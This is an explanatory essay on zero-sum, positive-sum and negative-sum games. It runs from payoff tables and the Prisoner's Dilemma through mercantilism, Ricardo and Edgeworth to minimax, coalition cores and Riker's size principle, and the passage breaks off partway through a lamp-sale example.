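# Zero-Sum, Positive-Sum and Negative-Sum Interaction, and Why Cooperation Is Easier to Model in Trade than in War

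## Sorting interactions by whether gains and losses add up

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an interaction is zero-sum when one party can gain only what another loses. It is positive-sum when the parties can end up with more between them than they would otherwise have had, and negative-sum when they end up with less. The usual examples are poker for zero-sum, a voluntary sale for positive-sum and war for negative-sum. Economists and political scientists use the terms to work out when cooperation benefits the parties. The contrast between the sale and the war is also part of a long argument about why models of cooperation have done better in economics than in international relations. The mathematician John von Neumann laid the foundations of game theory in a 1928 paper and developed it with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory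 of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

### Four small games

Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* defines a game as any situation whose outcome does not depend on one actor's choice alone. The actors are the players, and a strategy is a course of action open to a player. Each combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and a payoff is a number for how good that outcome is for one player. The payoff covers whatever the player cares about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions money, winning and feelings of guilt.

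In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a penny from Bob if the choices match and loses one to him if they differ. (In this table and the ones below, the row player's payoff comes first.)

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, and in every cell one player would have done better by choosing differently. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in this game has both players choosing at random with even odds. Game theorists call a randomised choice like this a mixed strategy.

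Suppose a seller would accept any price above $60 for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to $100. The proposed price is $80, and each can accept or refuse.

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller accepts** | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Acceptance by both is an equilibrium. So, a little oddly, is refusal by both, since neither can complete a sale alone.

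Two states claim a territory worth 100 to whoever holds it. They can divide it equally, or either can start a fight, in which each side loses 20 and has an even chance of winning the whole territory. The winner ends up with 80 and the loser with −20, so each side's expected payoff from fighting is 30.

| | B settles | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A settles** | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |
| **A fights** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

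The fight is negative-sum compared with the settlement because it leaves the two states with 60 between them instead of 100.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gets its name from a story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing as defecting. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives these payoffs:

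| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for the column player, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual cooperation. Any four numbers in the same order produce the dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. It holds even if a point means more to one prisoner than to the other.

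### A shared measure and a baseline

The sum labels require that comparison, except when the payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. Suppose matching pennies paid the winner 1 and the loser 0. The payoffs in every cell would then add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each payoff brings the total back to zero without giving either player a new reason to choose heads or tails. Constant-sum games can therefore be analyzed as zero-sum games.

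Outside that case, adding up payoffs can mislead. In game theory, payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The online essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* multiplies Alice's payoffs in matching pennies by 100. This leaves the game unchanged, but the two players' payoffs in each cell now add up to either 100 or 1.

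The same operations scramble the other labels. Take 4 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and all four totals turn negative. Or multiply only the column player's payoffs by 10. Before the change, the outcome in which the row player alone defects had a total of 5, and mutual defection had a total of 2. After it, the totals are 5 and 11. An outcome that looked positive-sum against mutual defection now looks negative-sum, and neither prisoner's preferences have changed at all. (Mutual cooperation still comes out ahead of mutual defection, as it must under any rescaling, because both players prefer it.)

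Adding up gains and losses is meaningful only in a unit that the parties share, usually money or some other resource. It helps to name the unit, because theft without damage is zero-sum in property but may not be zero-sum in well-being.

The sum also depends on the baseline, the outcome against which people count gains and losses. A commenter on the essay gives the example of two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to share the bar, positive-sum if they would otherwise have had no candy, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had a bar.

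Subtracting 30 from every payoff in the territorial table gives the table for the bicycle sale. People call the sale positive-sum because they compare its outcomes with no sale, and the war negative-sum because they compare its outcomes with peace. The labels therefore don't explain how trade differs from war. Tables this small leave out much of that difference, most importantly whether the parties would keep to a settlement after making it.

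Even when gains and losses are measured in money against a baseline, a positive-sum outcome can have a loser. *Positive sum doesn't mean “win-win”* (2026) uses the example of one party gaining $5 while another loses $2, and compares it to a government that takes someone's land without payment to build a railway that many people use. The winner could give the loser $3 and leave both ahead. To do this, the winner must be able to divide and transfer the gain, both must know the amounts, and the winner must be able to commit in advance to paying, since a winner who is free to keep the whole $5 has a reason to do so.

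Most positive-sum interactions include a zero-sum dispute over how to divide the gains. At a price *p* between 60 and 100, the seller of the bicycle gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so their combined gain is 40 at any price. Once both are sure that they want the sale, haggling only moves dollars from one to the other. Peaceful division of the territory works the same way, since if A gets *x*, B gets 100 − *x*. Each side expects 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives A between 30 and 70 (later theorists of war call this the bargaining range), but within that range each side wants a larger share.

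### Strictly opposed preferences

One part of the classification, strictly opposed preferences, does not require a common unit. Two players have strictly opposed preferences if, whenever one prefers outcome *s* to outcome *t*, the other prefers *t* to *s*. In symbols, *u*₁(*s*) ≥ *u*₁(*t*) exactly when *u*₂(*s*) ≤ *u*₂(*t*), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two players' payoffs. Checking this only requires comparing each player's payoffs with that same player's other payoffs.

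If the players' preferences are opposed over mixed strategies as well as definite choices, then *u*₂ = −α*u*₁ + β for some positive number α and number β. Changing the unit and zero point of one player's payoffs therefore makes the game zero-sum. Game theorists relied on this result from 1957 onwards, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou could find no published proof, so they gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), for games with finitely many strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser proved a much more general version in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024).

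The condition about mixed strategies matters because two sides can rank the divisions of a territory in exactly opposite order without being pure adversaries. Suppose A values all, half and none of the territory at 10, 5 and 0, while B, who dislikes risk, values them at 10, 8 and 0. A coin toss for the whole territory is worth 5 to each, but an equal division is worth 5 to A and 8 to B, so the division is better for B and no worse for A. Dividing a territory is strictly zero-sum only if both sides are indifferent to risk, as the earlier figures assumed.

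Pure opposition seems to be rare. The game theorist John Harsanyi remarked in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) that two-person zero-sum games have very few real applications outside the military field. Even there, two armies that both want to avoid ruin share an interest. According to Zagare and Slantchev, the economist Thomas Schelling said that one of the main contributions of his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) was the idea that conflict and common interest can go together, which he had thought obvious. Games in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide are called mixed-motive games. Examples include the sale, the territorial dispute and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

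### Common and competitive halves

How mixed the motives are is a question of degree, and for two players with money payoffs there is a neat way to see it. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide any such game into a cooperative and a competitive component. If an outcome pays *a* to one player and *b* to the other, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

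The common half gives both players the average of their payoffs, so in that half they are a team. The competitive half gives one player exactly what it takes from the other. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs now in dollars, the division looks like this:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common half | Competitive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only row defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
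| Only column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Against a cooperating partner, the row player who switches to defection loses 0.5 in the common half and gains 2.5 in the competitive half, a net gain of 2. Against a defecting partner, the row player who switches loses 1.5 and gains 2.5, a net gain of 1. In the common half alone, both players would always cooperate. Because the competitive gain is larger in both cases, both defect and reach an outcome that neither wants.

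In the territorial dispute, the common half is 50 for every peaceful division and 30 for a fight, while the competitive half ranges from −50 to 50 depending on who gets what. If fighting cost each side 1 instead of 20, the common half would vary only between 49 and 50, and the dispute would be nearly zero-sum. If it cost each side 1,000, the common half would fall to −950 in a fight, and the territory would hardly matter by comparison.

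The division also leads to a proposal that the players choose the outcome with the largest total, then divide that total according to the value of the competitive half, meaning the amount each could guarantee in that half against an opponent's best play. An earlier short version, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), has two hot-dog vendors choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they pick the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The best arrangement sends the $3 vendor to the beach alone, for $600, and the other to the airport, for $80. Under the proposal, the beach vendor then pays the other $160, leaving them with $440 and $240. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that this requires players who value money in proportion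 to its amount and can make binding agreements with side payments. Two vendors under the same local court can probably meet these conditions.

### Binding agreements and unplanned results

Game theorists use this requirement to separate cooperative from noncooperative games. In a cooperative game, by Harsanyi's account of Nash's distinction, the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. In a noncooperative game they can do neither, so every agreement has to rest on the players' own incentives. The names describe what the model assumes about commitment, and people may well cooperate in a noncooperative game. Cooperative models typically leave out the individual moves. They start from what each group of players could secure by acting together (the characteristic function), then look for divisions that no group could improve on by itself (the core). The two kinds of model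 give different results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 3 with a binding agreement and 1 without one. No authority stands above states to enforce their commitments, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so Zagare and Slantchev find it unsurprising that theorists of interstate conflict have preferred noncooperative models.

Trade has the same underlying problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are 3 for ending up with both caps, 2 for a swap, 1 if both keep what they have, and 0 for ending up with neither. These payoffs make the exchange a Prisoner's Dilemma. The bicycle table has no such dilemma because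 it rests on the assumption that the money and the bicycle change hands together.

An emergence-based explanation treats a large-scale pattern, such as a market price or a distribution of strength among states, as the unintended result of many separate choices. Game theory can accommodate such explanations, since the opening definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows for outcomes that none of the agents intended. But they fit poorly with the standard interpretation of equilibrium, in which rational players who know the whole game reason their way to it. Nash's doctoral dissertation contains another interpretation, which he called mass action. He imagined a large population for each position in the game, whose members meet at random again and again. They need not understand the game, and only learn from experience which strategies work. Nash argued that if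 behaviour settles down, the average behaviour in each population forms an equilibrium. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist Jörgen Weibull added that people who only copy strategies already in use can settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium, because nobody tries the better alternative. An unplanned pattern also need not benefit the people who produce it. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize names trade wars and excessive pollution as cases in which each party acts rationally but the collective result is irrational.

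## Trade as mutual gain and war as its opposite, up to 1881

From about the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, many European governments managed foreign trade on the assumption that one country's gain was another's loss. Historians call this mercantilism, and Adam Smith called it the mercantile system in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Its supporters largely identified a country's wealth with its gold and silver, which a country without mines could get only by selling more to foreigners than it bought from them. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so trade between nations is zero-sum when measured in bullion, leaving aside newly mined metal. Governments therefore taxed or banned imports, subsidised exports and founded colonies whose trade they could monopolise.

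The best reason for wanting bullion was war. In Smith's account of the argument, a country cut off from the rest of the world could manage with any amount of money, but one with fleets and armies abroad had to save up metal in peacetime to pay them. The philosopher David Hume, who opposed the mercantilists on most points, conceded a similar point in *Of Money* (1752). Within a kingdom, prices adjust to the quantity of money, so more money makes nobody richer. But a government can use the extra money in wars and negotiations, and trading states from Carthage to Holland had hired soldiers from their poorer neighbours. Military strength is also relative. If France and Britain both get richer but France can afford to add more regiments than Britain can, Britain may become less safe.

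### Hume and Smith on the balance of trade

Hume argued in *Of the Balance of Trade* (1752) that no country could keep a surplus of bullion for long. If four-fifths of Britain's money vanished overnight, wages and prices would fall in proportion, British goods would undercut everyone else's, and foreign buyers would bring the money back until prices were level again. If the money multiplied fivefold, British goods would become too expensive to export, imports would surge and the extra money would flow out. Hume compared this to water finding its level. He added that nobody worried about Yorkshire losing its money to London, though people would have if the Anglo-Saxon kingdoms had survived as separate states. A ruler could prevent the outflow by locking bullion in a treasury, but a weak state with a great treasure would soon fall prey to a poorer but stronger neighbour.

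That argument makes the contest for bullion futile. The companion essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, goes further, arguing that a neighbour's prosperity is an advantage, because neighbours with no industry have nothing to offer in exchange and because Britain had made most of its improvements over two centuries by imitating foreigners. Hume allowed one partial exception, the Dutch, who lived by carrying other people's goods and might lose business if those people learned to carry their own. He ended by praying, as a British subject, for the flourishing commerce of Germany, Spain, Italy "and even France itself", with which Britain was then at war.

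Smith rejected the military argument for accumulating gold and silver. Britain's most recent war with France had cost more than £90 million, over two-thirds of it spent abroad. The most exaggerated estimate he knew of put the country's gold and silver at £30 million. If Britain had paid in its own coin, the entire stock would have had to leave the country and return at least twice in six or seven years without anyone noticing. Britain had instead paid by exporting goods, mostly manufactures. Smith argued that armies live on consumable goods, so a country that produces plenty of what foreigners want can supply an army almost anywhere.

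This answers the concern about bullion but does not end the rivalry, since a richer neighbour can still maintain a larger army. Smith accepted that a neighbour's wealth was dangerous in war and politics, but he held that it was advantageous in trade, and he complained that merchants had taught nations that "their interest consisted in beggaring all their neighbours". He also made an exception to free trade for industries necessary to defence. The Navigation Act reserved much of Britain's carrying trade for British-owned ships with mostly British crews. Smith thought it bad for commerce but supported it because the country's safety depended on its sailors and ships, and he considered defence more important than opulence.

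### Ricardo's cloth and wine

Smith argued that a country should buy whatever foreigners can make more cheaply, just as a tailor buys shoes instead of making them. In David Ricardo's example in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), one country needs less labour than the other to produce both cloth and wine. The figures are the numbers of workers needed for a year to produce a given amount of cloth or wine.

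| | Cloth | Wine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England** | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| **Portugal** | 90 | 80 | 170 |

If each country makes both goods for itself, together they need 390 workers. If England makes all the cloth (200 workers) and Portugal all the wine (160), they need 360 for the same goods. Portugal is better than England at making both, but its advantage is larger in wine, so each worker it puts into cloth could have made more wine than an English worker could.

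The terms of exchange determine how the benefit is divided. At one lot of cloth for one lot of wine, England gets its wine for the work of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90. England would accept as little as five-sixths of a lot of wine for its cloth, because 100 English workers could make that much wine at home. Portugal would give as much as nine-eighths of a lot, which takes the same 90 workers as making the cloth. Nearly all the benefit goes to Portugal near the lower rate and to England near the higher one. As with the price of the bicycle, both sides want a deal but disagree about the terms.

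This is the textbook reading, but Ricardo did not do the addition himself. *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers* (Morales Meoqui, 2023) argues that Ricardo neither left the terms open nor meant to measure the gains from trade. On this reading, the numbers only illustrate that goods from different countries do not exchange in proportion to the labour used to make them, since England gives the product of 100 workers for the product of 80. The arithmetic is correct on either reading, but it may be wrong to attribute it to Ricardo.

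Ricardo explained the unequal exchange by the reluctance of owners to move their capital abroad. He admitted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if Portugal made all the cloth and all the wine. At the same rates of labour, that would take only 340 workers. English owners kept their capital at home because they feared for its safety when it was out of their sight, and disliked trusting themselves to "a strange government and new laws". Ricardo said he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

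The real trade between England and Portugal was also less free than the trade in Ricardo's example. The political economist Matthew Watson (2015) argues that dynastic wars, gunboat diplomacy and gold mined by slaves in Brazil had shaped it in England's favour, and that Ricardo must have known this. Both countries could still have gained compared with not trading, but Ricardo's four numbers do not include the effect of force on the terms of trade or the harm to the people in the mines.

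### The invisible hand

Mercantilists expected governments to direct trade. Smith thought that the separate decisions of people with capital to invest would direct it better. His account of how this happens became the first influential explanation in economics based on emergence, although Hume's earlier explanation of how money becomes distributed among countries had the same form.

Smith argued that investors prefer to invest close to home when rates of profit are similar, and that they invest where the product will be worth most because their profit comes out of that value. A country's annual revenue is the value of everything it produces in the year, so investors who try to make their own part of the product as valuable as possible tend to increase the total. Each investor intends only to get richer but is "led by an invisible hand" to benefit the public as well.

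One of his examples is a merchant in Amsterdam who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, and fruit and wine back. None of these goods needs to pass through Amsterdam. But the merchant is uneasy at having so much capital out of sight, so he pays for a second loading and extra duties to bring some of the goods home, and sells what he can there. When enough merchants do this, Amsterdam becomes a general market for the goods of all the countries they deal with, though none of them set out to create one.

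Smith also explains that merchants prefer to trade at home because they know better whom to trust and, if they are cheated, which laws let them seek redress. His argument therefore assumes secure property and enforced contracts. Without them, private profit need not add to public revenue. A merchant who could make more by arming a ship and seizing someone else's corn would still be following self-interest, but would add nothing to total wealth and would use up a ship and crew. Smith knew of cases like this. He wrote that the opening of America should have benefited both continents, but the "savage injustice of the Europeans" had made it ruinous for several of the countries they reached.

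The invisible hand in this passage works within a single society, with one set of courts. Ricardo extended the idea to all the world's nations, which had no courts above them. He wrote that under free commerce each country's pursuit of its own advantage serves the good of all and ties the nations together.

### Edgeworth's war and contract

Smith and Ricardo mostly took consent for granted. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used it to classify people's actions, which he assumed were motivated only by self-interest. He called an action contract if the others it affects consent to it and war if they do not, using both words in a wide sense. He meant this to cover the political struggle for power as well as the commercial struggle for wealth.

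Edgeworth's examples of war are a general or a fencer making a move, and a dealer lowering a price without a rival's consent. War in his sense is therefore not always negative-sum, because a price cut hurts the rival but can help customers by more. In his view, economic competition contains both war and contract. An auctioneer has a provisional contract with the latest bidder, and goes to war by dropping that bidder for a higher one, which Edgeworth called recontracting.

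He began his mathematics with two people who have agreed to change the terms between them "only by consent (not e.g. by violence)". Robinson Crusoe offers wages and Friday offers labour. From most combinations of wages and labour, some change would suit both of them. They can go on making such changes until they reach a contract from which any change that helps one hurts the other. The contract curve is the set of all contracts like this. If *x* is the wage, *y* the labour, *P* Crusoe's utility and *Π* Friday's, then every point on it satisfies

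(∂*P*/∂*x*)(∂*Π*/∂*y*) − (∂*P*/∂*y*)(∂*Π*/∂*x*) = 0.

A little more labour is worth the same amount of extra wages to both of them, so no change to the labour or wages would benefit them both.

The relevant part of the curve runs from the contract that leaves Friday no better off than he would be with no contract to the one that leaves Crusoe no better off. Both want to be somewhere on it, but along it their interests are directly opposed, and self-interest alone does not determine where they stop. Edgeworth thought the characteristic evil of such situations was deadlock, followed by the temptation to lie and haggle. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, add that the result between two people probably depends on personality, culture and the timing of offers. A referee could name a price at which both would trade the same amounts, but two people bargaining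 face to face have no reason to treat any price as fixed.

### More traders

Edgeworth's remedy for the indeterminacy of bargaining was competition. Suppose one trader has 10 units of wine and another has 10 of cloth, and each values a bundle at the square root of the product of the two amounts. Four units of each are worth 4, and wine without cloth is worth nothing. On the contract curve, each trader ends up with equal amounts of the two goods. The wine trader could have anywhere from 1 to 9 units of each, with the rest going to the cloth trader.

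With a second, identical trader on each side, an agreement that gives each wine trader 3 of each good and each cloth trader 7 can break down. One cloth trader can abandon the other and deal with both wine traders. Together the three have 20 units of wine and 10 of cloth. If each wine trader takes 4.6 of wine and 2.3 of cloth, and the cloth trader takes the remaining 10.8 and 5.4, the bundles are worth about 3.25 to each wine trader and 7.64 to the cloth trader, so all three gain. The abandoned cloth trader is left with no wine and has to offer the wine traders something better. Any agreement that gives each wine trader less than about 4.14 of each good can break down in this way. If each wine trader starts with more than 5.86, the wine traders can undercut each other in the same way.

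| Traders on each side | Amount of each good a wine trader can end up with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 4.14 to 5.86 |
| 3 | 4.49 to 5.51 |
| 10 | 4.87 to 5.13 |
| 100 | 4.99 to 5.01 |

As the number of traders grows, the range narrows toward 5, what everyone would choose if wine and cloth exchanged one for one at a market price. According to Creedy's *Interpretations of Mathematical Psychics* (1980), economists long neglected this part of the book, until Martin Shubik connected it with game theory in a 1959 paper. Later theorists proved that the core shrinks to competitive prices under much more general conditions.

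Having many traders settles the price only if they are free to leave one partner for another without a third party's permission, and to split their business among several partners. If two identical sellers have one bicycle each and face two identical buyers, the price can fall anywhere between $60 and $100, because a seller cannot supply half a bicycle to each buyer. Edgeworth noticed the same problem with masters and servants, when each servant can work for only one master and each master employs only one servant. The range widens again when traders combine. If 100 traders on each side form two blocs of 50, the outcome is as uncertain as it would be with two traders on each side. He argued that this is why workers stand to gain from trade unions, contrary to what economists had told them.

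States are few, and each bargains as a single bloc. Edgeworth saw the same indeterminacy between nations, and between classes and sexes, because they have nothing like a perfect market to narrow the range of possible agreements. He expected people to feel this indeterminacy more as contract replaced force and custom. He proposed arbitration guided by the greatest total utility of everyone concerned.

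Edgeworth developed no theory of war comparable to his theory of contract. In his account of recontracting, the only hostile act is to trade with someone else, and the abandoned cloth trader still has the 10 units of cloth he brought to market. Nobody can burn the cloth or threaten to. Violence would also move the ends of the contract curve. Friday will refuse any contract worse than working for himself, but if Crusoe can beat him for refusing, he may accept much less. How much less depends on what Crusoe can do to him and whether Friday believes he would do it. Edgeworth's equations apply only once both have agreed not to use violence.

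## Coalition theory in markets and in pure division, 1928 to 1969

Edgeworth's theory of contract began with two people who had given up violence. Von Neumann's 1928 paper on parlour games dealt with two-player zero-sum games, in which no contract can benefit both players.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose a raider can attack one of two depots, and a defender has enough troops to guard one. The northern depot holds 3 tons of supplies and the southern depot holds 1. The raider takes everything from an unguarded depot and nothing from a guarded one. The table gives the raider's gain in tons, which is also the defender's loss.

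| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| **Raider attacks north** | 0 | 3 |
| **Raider attacks south** | 1 | 0 |

If both make definite choices, the raider can't be sure of getting anything, while the defender can be sure of losing no more than 1 ton by guarding the north. Randomising makes the two guarantees equal on average. If the raider attacks the north with probability 1/4 and the south with probability 3/4, the expected gain is 3/4 of a ton whichever depot the defender guards. If the defender guards the north with probability 3/4 and the south with probability 1/4, the expected loss is 3/4 of a ton whichever depot the raider attacks. The raider usually attacks the smaller depot because the defender usually guards the larger one. Either side could publish these odds without doing worse, as long as the actual draw stayed secret.

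Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a number like this, which game theorists call its value. If *p* and *q* are the players' mixed strategies and *E*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's expected payoff, then

max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

The left side, the maximin, is the most the first player can guarantee. The right side, the minimax, is the least to which the second player can hold the first. According to Bellman's *The Theory of Games* (1957), the mathematician Émile Borel had begun the systematic theory, but von Neumann independently derived its basic result.

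### Haywood's two battles

American military doctrine in the early 1950s required a commander to choose the most promising course of action given what the enemy could do. Guessing what the enemy intended to do was riskier. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) analyzed two decisions from the Second World War to show that this doctrine was close to von Neumann's theory.

In early 1943 a Japanese convoy was about to carry reinforcements from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could sail north of the island, where rain and poor visibility were forecast, or south, where the forecast was clear. Either route took three days. The American general George Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his aircraft. Koudela's *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak* reproduces Haywood's estimates of how many days of bombing would follow.

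| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Kenney concentrates on the north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Kenney concentrates on the south** | 1 | 3 |

Kenney could guarantee at least two days of bombing by concentrating on the north, and the Japanese could limit the bombing to two days by sailing north. Both sides chose the north, which was an equilibrium. The bombers sank all eight transports. According to Koudela, the Japanese decision was still not a mistake, because a similar convoy had got through two months earlier and the Japanese did not know about the Americans' new bombing technique. Haywood's table counts the days of bombing but not the damage each day would do.

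The second decision came in August 1944 near Avranches in Normandy, where the American advance depended on a narrow gap. General Omar Bradley could reinforce the gap, send his reserves east to harass a German retreat, or keep them where they were for a day. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. Haywood could only rank the six outcomes from Bradley's best to his worst.

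| | Von Kluge attacks | Von Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley reinforces the gap** | Gap holds (5th) | Weak pressure on the retreat (4th) |
| **Bradley sends reserves east** | Germans close the gap (6th) | Strong pressure on the retreat (2nd) |
| **Bradley waits a day** | Gap holds and Germans are encircled (1st) | Moderate pressure on the retreat (3rd) |

This table has no equilibrium in definite choices, although Zagare and Slantchev describe the choices in both battles as equilibria. If Bradley waits, von Kluge should withdraw. If von Kluge withdraws, Bradley should send his reserves east. If Bradley sends them east, von Kluge should attack, and if von Kluge attacks, Bradley should wait. The cautious choices were for Bradley to wait and von Kluge to withdraw. Koudela considers both generals' decisions rational, but Hitler ordered von Kluge to attack, and German losses were catastrophic.

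To calculate the best odds for a mixed strategy, Haywood would have needed numerical values for the outcomes, not just a ranking. Nearly fifty years later, Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, observed that the US Army still had no official method for putting a value on the result of a battle, and proposed a ten-step method.

The US Naval War College began teaching Haywood's article, which became one of the most cited in military operations research. Ravid's *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990) reports that facts revealed long after Haywood's article was published affect its central argument. According to Zagare and Slantchev, scholars of international relations took little notice of Haywood's article, understandably, since they mostly wanted to know why wars begin and end, and the commanders in his article could not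 choose to stop fighting.

### From two players to many

With three players, even a zero-sum game gives some of them something to agree about, because two can combine against the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by treating each possible coalition as one player and everyone outside it as a single opponent. If the total is constant, the minimax theorem gives the amount that the coalition can secure. The characteristic function lists these amounts. If *N* is the set of all players and *S* is a coalition, *v*(*S*) is what *S* can secure, and the outsiders can secure the rest:

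*v*(*S*) + *v*(*N* without *S*) = *v*(*N*).

A division is in the core when it distributes exactly *v*(*N*) and gives the members of every coalition *S* a total, *x*(*S*), of at least *v*(*S*), so that no coalition can do better by itself. The mathematicians Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley developed this idea at Princeton in the early 1950s. According to Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, Martin Shubik, the economist in their circle, noticed that Edgeworth's contract curve already contained the idea.

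In the earlier dispute between two states over a territory worth 100, the core is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that give each state at least 30. If fighting wasted nothing, each could secure 50, the total would be constant, and the core would contain only the equal division.

### Why pure division has no stable outcome

Suppose three equally strong states, A, B and C, have to divide a territory worth 100, and any two of them can take all of it at no cost. A and B form an alliance and take 50 each. C then offers B 60 to change sides, which leaves 40 for C. A would now get nothing, so A offers C an equal split. That leaves B with nothing, and B can offer A 60.

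No division ends this, because none is in the core. A division in the core would have to give each pair of states at least 100 between them. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each state twice, so the three states would need at least 150 altogether, but there is only 100.

The core is also empty in every constant-sum game in which some players can gain by forming a coalition. If a division *x* is in the core, any coalition *S* gets at least *v*(*S*), and the outsiders get at least what they can secure together. These two amounts add up to the total, so each side gets exactly its amount. This also holds when *S* is a single player, so each player gets exactly what they could secure alone. A coalition therefore secures only the sum of what its members could secure separately, and they have no reason to form it. If any coalition can secure more than that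 sum, no division is in the core.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a solution differently, as a set of divisions taken together. For the three states, one such set is the three divisions in which two states get 50 each and the other gets nothing. Any division outside the set gives at least two states less than 50, so those two would prefer to split the territory equally between themselves. None of the three divisions can displace another, because only one state would gain. A division outside the set can still upset each of them. For example, if A and B have 50 each, B and C would both gain by taking 60 and 40. The solution describes a pattern of alliances but does not predict which one will form or how long it will last.

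An empty core requires that groups smaller than the whole be strong, but it does not require all-out opposition. In their 1963 paper, Shapley and Shubik varied how much a pair of players can secure in a three-player game. The results, restated for a territory worth 100, are as follows.

| What any two states can secure | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|
| 100 | None |
| 66⅔ | Only the equal division |
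| 33⅓ | Any division that gives no state more than 66⅔ |
| 0 | Every division |

If the allies lose something by taking the territory, a stable division exists only when the loss is at least a third of the territory's value. Shapley and Shubik associated the two extreme cases, in which a pair can take everything or nothing, more with politics than with economics. In economics, each person who joins a group usually adds to what it can earn.

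### Riker's size principle

The political scientist William Riker used the theory of constant-sum coalitions to predict how large alliances would be. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) he argued that when players are rational, have perfect information and can pay each other, "only minimal winning coalitions occur", meaning coalitions that would stop winning if they lost any member.

Suppose five equally strong states each stake 20, and any three can take everything. Three winners gain 40 from two losers, or about 13 each. Four winners gain 20 from one loser, or 5 each. A coalition of all five gains nothing because there is no loser to take from. Each unnecessary ally therefore leaves less to win and more members to share it. Riker expected larger coalitions when leaders were unsure how much strength they needed, since a spare ally could keep them from falling short.

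Riker applied the principle to the alliances that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Each alliance broke up soon after defeating every serious opponent. He argued that the victors had become a coalition of everyone who mattered, so some of them could gain more only by taking it from the others.

Zagare and Slantchev write that the theory attracted much attention from scholars of alliances and greatly sped up the acceptance of game theory in political science. But three cases are not much evidence, and in all of them the allies had also lost the enemy that had brought them together, which may alone explain why they broke up. The argument also depends heavily on the total being constant. If the victors of a war can save money on armies or earn more from trade by staying on good terms, expelling one of them may leave the rest worse off. The principle also predicts only how large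 the winning coalition will be. Among the three states dividing a territory, every two-state alliance is a minimal winning coalition, so Riker's prediction is always correct even though the states change partners endlessly.

### One seller and two buyers

Suppose a seller will not sell a lamp for less than 10, Ann would pay up to 20 for it, and Ben would pay up to 15. The seller and Ann can gain a total of 10 by trading, and the seller and Ben can gain 5. All three together can also gain only 10, because there is only one lamp. Ann and Ben can gain nothing without the seller.

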